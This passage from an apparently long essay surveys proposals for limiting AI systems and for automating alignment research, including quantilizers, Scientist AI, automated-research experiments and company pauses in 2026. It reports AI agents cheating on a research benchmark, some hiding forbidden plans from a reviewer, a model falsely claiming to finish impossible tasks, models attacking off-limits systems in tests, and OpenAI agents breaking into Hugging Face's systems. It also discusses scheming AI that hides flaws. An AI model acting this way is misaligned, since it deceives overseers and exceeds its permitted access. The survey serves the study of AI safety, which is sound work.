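He did not claim that services would be safe in every case. People could use them to build the self-modifying agents he hoped to make unnecessary, or to cause harm deliberately. Several services might also interact in ways that amount to an agent nobody designed, and he called for more research on preventing this. He thought it was a particularly hard problem that people might build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money.

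Drexler's separation of development from use has held up better than his expectation that each system would have a narrow job. Companies train a model centrally and test it before release, and the copies customers use do not rewrite themselves. But a single model now translates, writes software and gives medical advice, so its job has no clear limits. Companies also sell such models as agents that carry out long tasks.

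### AI systems that buy time

Some proposals limit an AI's purpose instead of its power. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel suggested building an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, control large numbers of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and people would use the time to work out what that AI should be like. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a nanny that would permanently prevent far more intelligent AI.

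Goertzel's argument depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a Friendly AI. One reason to believe this is that the nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence. If each change carried the one-in-a-million risk used earlier, a nanny that changed itself once a day would have a 0.93 probability of keeping its goals for 200 years, while one that made 1,000 changes a day would have practically no chance of doing so.

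The premise is weaker for values. The nanny would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. To apply this rule, it has to work out what people would want with better information, which is a small version of coherent extrapolated volition. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference article, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

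Goertzel agreed that nobody could specify the AI Nanny's goals precisely. He would have instructed it to listen when thoughtful people said it was misinterpreting its goals, but he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He defended the proposal, arguing that people should compare the risk with the alternatives and learn how the AI Nanny behaves before giving it much power.

MIRI preferred a much more limited AI. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. People would need a long, stable period to decide what that future should be, so they would first have to end the risk that someone might build a catastrophic AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to use an AI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks and so develop a technology that removes the risk. This AI should have only the capabilities those tasks require, because every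 extra capability makes alignment harder.

*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* addresses two misunderstandings of MIRI's proposal. MIRI was describing what it saw as the most likely route to success and did not itself intend to build the AI. It also meant "minimal" to describe the AI's capabilities, not the alignment work. In MIRI's view, developers should design the system to fail safely even if it turned out to be far more intelligent than they intended. Relying only on its limited capabilities for safety would put them in "a really bad state".

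*Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, argues that telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is still difficult but may be much easier than describing everything people value. The AI can also ask its users questions before and during the task. According to the entry, limiting an AI to such tasks might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also creates a new danger, because an AI that follows orders will tempt whoever controls it to misuse it.

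| Proposal | What it leaves out | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A specification of values | Plans and explanations that people can check |
| AI services | One goal for the whole system | Control over how services combine and who uses them |
| AI nanny | Humanity's long-term values | Goals that stay fixed for up to 200 years, and a good estimate of what people would oppose |
| Minimal task AI | Humanity's long-term values | A safe description of the task, openness to correction, and developers who understand how the system works |

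The last row contains much of MIRI's original research programme. Corrigibility remains unsolved in the form MIRI studied. MIRI also wanted the project to have tight security, trustworthy leaders and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. In 2017, it did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

### A partial guarantee from limited optimisation

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" comes with a mathematical guarantee, and its designers don't have to say what counts as harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her work with the example of an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market. An AI that looks for the most profitable plan might cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

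A quantilizer begins with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. The designers choose a distribution they trust to be fairly safe, such as one that describes what careful human traders do. *When to use quantilization* defines a *q*-quantilizer as a system that ranks these actions by how well it predicts they will achieve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

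If *q* is 0.01, the AI discards the worst-ranked 99 per cent of the distribution and makes the remaining actions 100 times as likely, so that their probabilities still add up to 1. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as before. In general:

Probability that the quantilizer takes an action ≤ (1/*q*) × probability under the base distribution

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action would do (zero or more) and adding up over all actions gives the guarantee:

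Expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose the traders have 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which causes a disaster with a harm of 1. Their expected harm is 0.0001. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is also the most profitable. An AI that always picks the most profitable plan will choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its expected harm is 0.01. If the disastrous plan is not among those 100, the quantilizer's expected harm is zero.

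| *q* | Plans the AI picks from | Upper limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is only as reliable as the base distribution. If the traders' true expected harm is 0.002, the limit at *q* = 0.01 rises to 0.2, and the calculation gives no sign of the mistake. Designers would probably have to learn the distribution from records of human behaviour, which contain few examples of rare disasters. The distribution also has to describe actions that are safe when the AI takes them, because a plan that is safe for a trader with a small account may be dangerous for an AI that manages a large share of the market.

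*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to start from human behaviour. People may forget some kinds of failure when they write down a goal, but they ought to remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures they forget should therefore be rare among their own actions, as the guarantee requires.

Repeated use weakens the protection. If a quantilizer makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the traders. Yudkowsky's argument about compounding risk applies here too, although the designers can calculate how fast the risk grows if they know the base distribution.

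The same formula also limits the benefits. If careful researchers would have a one in a million chance of finding a cure, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. It can reliably match the better work of capable people, but not produce plans they would almost never think of. Designers can lower *q* to get more ambitious plans, but halving *q* doubles the limit on harm.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved a similar result for an AI whose observed rewards are sometimes false. The AI explores the possible situations, then randomly picks one whose observed reward is above some threshold and stays there. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, one situation in 100 reports a false reward, and the threshold is 0.9. The proof assumes that good situations are common enough for at least a tenth of all situations to pass the threshold. At most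 a tenth of those that pass can then have false rewards, so the AI's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the same conditions, the ordinary learning agents in the paper could lose almost all the available reward, because they seek the highest observed reward.

In the paper, simpler ways of adding randomness did not give comparable protection. However, the AI has to visit every situation before choosing, so the result is of little use where one visit could be fatal.

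### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replaced the trusted record of behaviour with a trusted description of the world. Their framework has three parts:

- *The world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
- *The safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
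- *The verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid. The world model describes the power stations, the lines and the range of possible demand. Under the specification, no line may carry more than its safe load. The verifier tries to prove that the probability of the AI overloading a line is less than one in a million per day. If it can't, the operators don't use the AI.

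Limiting an AI to one job, such as running a power grid, avoids the need for most of a theory of values, because the specification covers only the harms that matter for that job. It also reduces the need to understand the AI's reasoning, since the proof can be about the actions that reach the grid. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to cover, because its world model would have to describe what millions of people might do with its answers, and its specification would have to define harm in almost every area of life.

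Fox and Sotala's warning about safety proofs also applies here, because the world model may omit something important. Proponents reply that operators can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup system when they differ. That works for a grid, where engineers already have backup systems and can notice a fault in time, but it would not work if the first sign of a mistake were an irreversible disaster.

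Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to use advanced AI to help experts write the world models and proofs, then use these to check AI systems in areas such as energy networks. Its first phase mainly funded mathematical groundwork, including languages for writing models and specifications. This work is useful even for a small system, but a harder test is building a world model of something as complicated as a hospital and getting experts to agree that it is accurate enough.

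### Prediction without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, has also proposed an AI with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called it "Scientist AI". One part of the system would develop theories to explain what it has observed and assign each a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions. Neither part would choose its outputs for their effect on the world.

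The design resembles Karnofsky's tool but addresses some of Yudkowsky's objections. Training would reward the system for assigning accurate probabilities rather than for pleasing its users, so it would have no reason to adjust its answers to suit their reactions. It would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact to repeat.

Bengio and colleagues expected people to want agents anyway, so they proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In a separate 2024 paper, Bengio and others examined how such a system should handle uncertainty, looking for limits on the probability of harm that would hold even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

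A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.3. The average risk is:

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.0309

A guardrail that blocks actions with an average risk above 5 per cent would allow this one. A more cautious guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, calculates a 30 per cent risk, and blocks the action. The cautious guardrail is safer, but in this example it relies on a theory that is probably false, so it will also block many harmless actions.

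Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. At that point the design was a research plan supported by theorems, which did not show that a trained neural network would give accurate probabilities. A network might predict well in training and still give poor estimates in the unfamiliar situations where a guardrail matters most. An operator could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then taking that action. Whether the system pursues goals therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its design.

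### Whether people would accept the limits

Every limit described here has a drawback. The quantilizer gives up the best plans, the guardrail blocks harmless actions, and the tool has to wait for a person. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that much software already acts without human approval, because human advice is too slow or adds too little. High-frequency trading programs, for example, place orders in microseconds.

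In a discussion on Arbital, one participant argued that an AI that needs human instructions for every medium-term or long-term choice would be at a great disadvantage, especially if people need advice from other AIs that also need instructions. If each decision requires advice from ten such AIs, three layers of advice require more than 1,000 human decisions. The participant proposed that the AI should consult people only occasionally and otherwise predict what they would say. The reply was that a powerful AI might then find plans that people would approve by mistake. Saving human effort in this way brings back some of the danger that human control was meant to prevent.

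A developer who dislikes the drawbacks of these limits can leave them out. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to seek power by releasing an agent would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy is security that prevents such releases. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers the theory, but it implies that tool AI can't protect the world by itself. Drexler thought the problem would be smaller because services would provide nearly everything people wanted from an agent. The demand for agents that carry out whole tasks is evidence against this view, although most of those agents are still far from the open-ended, self-modifying kind he had in mind.

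MIRI and Goertzel wanted the limited AI to deal with other developers itself. Such an AI must be powerful enough to affect everyone else's projects, so a mistake in its design could be catastrophic. A translation service is much easier to trust, but it does nothing to stop a dangerous AI in another laboratory. The guardrail falls between these extremes, because developers could add it to agents they already sell, and a government could require it without banning agents. The guardrail would still need to work on AI systems more capable than itself.

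### Defining harm

A limited AI needs some account of what it must not do, so its designers still face part of the value problem. Arbital's contributors hoped to avoid much of that problem by asking for low impact. An AI told to paint one car pink should change as little else as possible and tell its users about any large effects it expects. It doesn't have to know which effects are bad, because people can decide that. But "impact" is also hard to define. One contributor warned that a naive definition could lead an AI to reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact.

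Participants on both sides of that discussion thought that preventing the worst outcomes might not require a complete theory of value. One argued that an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of ethics to predict that its user would object to being killed. The other thought it more likely than not that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would be much harder to build than one that carries out limited tasks and checks large effects with people. These are opinions about designs that nobody has finished, but the reasoning is plausible for harms that people can recognise in advance, such as an overloaded power line or a dead patient.

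The case for limiting AI systems by design is less convincing for harms that depend on people's judgement. Designers who want to forbid manipulation have to distinguish it from honest persuasion, and to stop an AI from taking control away from people, they have to decide how much reliance on its advice is too much. A guardrail could estimate risk under several plausible definitions of harm and block an action if it counts as harmful under any of them. But with a broad enough set of definitions, the guardrail would block nearly all advice on important decisions, and with a narrow set it would miss harms its designers had not thought of.

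## AI systems that do alignment research

People could also use a limited AI to work on the theory of Friendly AI. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012, and in the 2013 dispute Wei Dai proposed a heuristic AI that would design a safer successor. Researchers now call the idea automated alignment research. If it works, a stopgap AI would do much of the work on the theory, as well as giving researchers more time to finish it.

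### Fifty years of work in a month

In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build an AGI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs running 1,200 times faster than people should be able to do it in less than a month. The AIs would not have to be much more intelligent than people.

The arithmetic is right. At that speed, an AI does 100 years of thinking in a month, so in that month 100 AIs do 10,000 researcher-years of work and 500 do 50,000. The human team would need at most 2,500. The conclusion would hold even if every step had to wait for the one before it, because 50 years of thinking would take an AI only 15 days.

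Some steps don't get faster, however. People check results at human speed, and an experiment may take just as long however fast the AI thinks. If *f* is the share of the 50 years that goes into such steps, and they have to happen one after another:

Time needed = 50 years × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/1,200)

| Share of the work at human speed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 15 days |
| 1 part in 1,200 | 1 month |
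| 1 per cent | 6.5 months |
| 10 per cent | 5 years |
| 50 per cent | 25 years |

To finish within a month, people can spend only about 15 days on the work they must do themselves. Shulman proposed splitting the work into small questions, such as asking for a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. The AIs could check one another while people inspected a random sample. Wei Dai thought this quite risky, because human monitoring would have to be minimal and experience with slower AIs would not prepare designers to control faster ones. Shulman replied that he had not claimed it was risk-free. If checking takes 1 per cent of the work, a weaker form of his argument still holds, because six and a half months is far less than 50 years.

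Shulman also assumed that the AIs would be good at the same things as human researchers. Wei Dai doubted this. He thought that building a Friendly AI required solving philosophical problems, and that an AI could be a powerful planner without being able to solve them. Such an AI would do more to speed up AI development than to make it safe. Shulman agreed that uneven abilities would make matters worse, but thought a technically skilled AI could still write software to detect unwanted behaviour, or help build other AIs that were better at philosophy.

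The argument depends most on its first premise, that a small group of people could solve the problem in 50 years. MIRI's record gives little support for this premise on values, and even ten thousand researcher-years don't help with a question that the researchers don't know how to approach.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI adopted a plan much like Shulman's. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

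To do this, the team needed a way to train an AI on tasks that people can't judge reliably. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues published an experiment in which a weak AI stood in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on a task, using correct answers.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much more capable model, the student, on those labels.
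4. They compared the student with an identical model trained on correct answers.

Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the student would score 90 if trained on correct answers. A student that learns from the supervisor's answers and copies its mistakes also scores 60, which recovers none of the gap, and one that scores 84 recovers 80 per cent of it. GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and a method that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers.

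The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. With the basic method, the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This matters for the theory because, of the tasks tested, predicting preferences was the closest to learning human values. Burns and colleagues could also score the student against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman AI would often lack.

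Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show whether the plan could have worked.

### Correcting faults that a benchmark can measure

By 2026 AI agents were capable enough for researchers to test the idea directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find training methods that correct known faults in other models. They chose ten faults that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly have:

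- agreeing with a user's false belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They could measure all ten with existing tests. This made the experiment practical and comparatively safe, but it also excluded any fault that nobody yet knows how to measure.

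For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its proposed method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

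A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

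For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They also appeared for almost every fault when another AI questioned the model in conversations of up to five turns. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour rather than just teaching them to pass the tests.

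Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers who ran the study did not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents learned from about 150 attempts at each fault. Taking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates the AI's success. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true level, compared with about one for the highest of the roughly four human ideas for each fault. The result does show that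 agents can search for methods cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150.

The agents mostly refined existing methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same basic approach from earlier research. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI rated as novel enough. The winning method did much better in conversations designed to reveal power-seeking, but worse in those designed to reveal sycophancy.

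In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the case that matters for a takeoff, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts had raised the early version's safety score to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

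Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiment, and none of the 39 was among the methods they reported. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases and could have shared the blind spots of the AI that cheated.

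### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a different kind of task. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of AI use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

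The original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They had no complaint about the engineering. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met, but the agents' judgement was much worse. In the study of personas, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

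The agents also had plenty of warning. They had other AIs review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't reconsider the research design. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The original authors knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

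Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one experiment and badly in the other, so the difference probably came largely from the tasks. In the first, the agents could see from a score whether each change had helped, and they could try again about 150 times. In the second, an agent had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Much of the unfinished theory of Friendly AI is like the second task, though newer models may be better at such tasks.

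### What a proof checker can settle

Automation looks most promising for the mathematical part of the theory, because a computer can check a proof, so no one has to trust whoever wrote it. The program Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company published complete Lean proofs for all of them.

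OpenAI's larger release on 6 October was less thoroughly checked. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts it considered significant. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI said its own audit had found the errors, but Scientific American credited outside experts.

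The 17 withdrawn or corrected manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the actual error rate could be higher because nobody had independently checked many of the others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs not checked in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

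Understanding the results was also difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem even when they can't follow the argument. But they still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says and decide whether the assumptions are reasonable.

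For a theory of Friendly AI, those remaining judgements are a large part of the work:

| Part of the theory | What a proof checker could confirm | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under self-modification | An idealised agent approves only successors that keep its goals | Whether a real AI is enough like that agent |
| Decision theory | A rule has certain properties | Whether a good rule should have those properties |
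| Openness to correction | A design meets a formal version of the five shutdown conditions | Whether the conditions describe what people want from a shutdown |
| Specification of values | A plan satisfies a written specification | Whether the specification describes what people value |

An AI could prove that a plan makes as many people smile as possible, and the proof checker Lean would accept the proof, but a mathematical proof can't establish whether that is a good goal.

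OpenAI's results make it plausible that AI systems could now do much of the kind of mathematics that MIRI worked on for a decade. That would remove one cause of the theory's slow progress, the shortage of researchers. But AI systems would not help specify human values until someone states that problem precisely. If that problem would take up half of Shulman's 50 years and people had to do all the work on it themselves, the project would still take 25 years.

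### Trusting the AI before the theory exists

People need a reason to trust an AI before they rely on its account of how to make AI safe. A theory of Friendly AI would give them one, but that theory is what they are asking the AI to produce.

The danger is clearest if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. It could hide flaws in its research or hold back its best ideas. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued that the research could be dangerously misleading even if the AI is not scheming.

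Under one plan, each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. People can easily check some of the work, such as whether a program runs. Other tasks, such as deciding how far good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use, have no clear standard of success, and people tend to judge the results wrongly. Training an AI to win human approval for such work removes only the mistakes that people notice.

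In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but in alignment the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous AI. There is also some reason to worry about current models' honesty as researchers. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5, given an impossible programming task, falsely claimed to have finished it in 29 per cent of cases.

Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten studies then find nothing wrong. Each study would miss a scheming AI half the time and would never raise a false alarm. If the studies fail independently, all ten would miss a scheming AI with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, and the chance that this AI is scheming falls to about one in 4,100.

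If there is also a 10 per cent chance that all the studies depend on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss a scheming AI, then the chance that the AI is scheming is about one in 41. That is a hundred times higher, even though the ten results are the same. Copies of one AI are especially prone to this kind of correlated failure because they share their training, and the AI under investigation may have had similar training too.

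Yudkowsky's argument about compounding risk applies here too, since each new generation brings another chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor.

### Carlsmith's answer

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people could use AI to help solve alignment before they know how to build a superintelligence they could trust. They would first need an AI that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts, which they could continue to supervise. This AI should be easier to build safely, and it could then help with the remaining research.

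Carlsmith divided alignment research by how people evaluate it. They can evaluate empirical research by running experiments and testing predictions, but they mostly have to think and argue about conceptual research, such as clarifying what an agent is or making an overall case that a system is safe. He proposed automating empirical research first, then using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. He thought people might reach this stage without major conceptual advances, just as they might build an AI that does physics without doing much new physics themselves.

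Researchers could test some of the methods for checking conceptual work by experiment. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. If an AI trained on easy problems also does well on moderately hard ones, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for people to judge.

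A scheming AI could distort this evidence. Carlsmith compared the problem to judging an alibi. A detailed and consistent story is evidence of innocence if the suspect couldn't have invented it, but a superintelligence could invent one. He thought that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research might not be schemers, particularly if they arrived soon and resembled the models of 2025. Otherwise, people would have to detect and prevent scheming, or use the AI only for work they could check very strictly. He considered the last option frightening and wanted it to be temporary.

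The experiments of 2026 support only part of Carlsmith's first stage. Chen and colleagues' agents raised numerical scores, which Carlsmith regards as easier to evaluate than ordinary science. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions closer to the empirical research he wants to automate, and the agents lacked the judgement to do it well. Later models may not have these weaknesses, but the evidence so far does not show that an AI can do empirical alignment research as well as the best people.

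The second stage is harder to defend for values. Researchers can test an AI on string theory by withholding results that experts already know, but they have no agreed answer to withhold about what an AI should value. Carlsmith points out that philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about conclusions. A test based on that agreement might show that an AI argues well, yet people could still disagree about whether its specification of human values was right.

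A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* saw a more general disadvantage. Developers can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again if they fail, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and a serious mistake may be permanent. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, a worry already raised in the 2013 discussion. Carlsmith acknowledges both differences but replies that companies also need to evaluate work that has no simple score, so they have a commercial reason to develop methods that alignment researchers could use.

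His answer does show that the plan is not circular in principle. People can check a theorem without trusting the AI that proved it, and they can supervise an AI of roughly human ability without a theory that covers superintelligence. They would still have to judge the assumptions and choose the values, and Shulman's calculation shows that even a small amount of human work would quickly come to take up most of the schedule. Carlsmith therefore thought that restraint in developing more capable AI would remain extremely important even after people had automated alignment research. He added that such research could be useful even if it didn't solve the problem, because it might produce evidence of danger strong enough to persuade people to stop.

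## Pauses and safety thresholds at AI companies

The restraint Carlsmith wanted would itself be a stopgap. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked, among other strategic questions, how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly. He also asked which problems people have to solve themselves and which they could leave to an AI. The two questions are linked, because people need less time if an AI can do more of the work.

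A delay doesn't make an AI safer unless people use the time well. Companies have tried delays of days or weeks, and some people want delays of years or decades.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer undertakes to have certain safeguards ready. If a model reaches the level before the safeguards are ready, the developer holds it back. OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied them to GPT-6 Astra:

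1. *Evaluation.* A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on one benchmark, but it might have met the material in training, so OpenAI built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model themselves.
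2. *Safeguards.* OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. The second danger exists during development as well as after release.
3. *Decision.* On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, and delayed parts of its development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was at that level and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

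This approach needs much less theory than Friendly AI does. The developer asks whether a model could do a particular kind of serious harm, and whether particular measures would prevent it. But the answers come from tests, which have limits. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

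In another set of tests, OpenAI tempted the models to attack systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. A perfect score like Astra's is encouraging, but a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 such tests in a row. That calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

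### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into safety levels and set safeguards for each. As Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

A promise to pause at a safety threshold delays a model only if the model is ready before its safeguards are. Anthropic had its third level of safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it applied them because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

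Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was concerned about what would happen if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them.

That is a reasonable concern, but the change removes the promise in a close race, when it was most likely to matter because companies have the least time to prepare safeguards. The episode also shows that a company can rewrite any voluntary threshold when it becomes hard to keep.

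### Three pauses at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI paused work three times after its models exceeded the access it had given them. The most serious incident was in July, when a group of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

| Pause | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Several weeks before 20 July |
| July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned training run | After two weeks; 28 August for the largest run |
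| September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |

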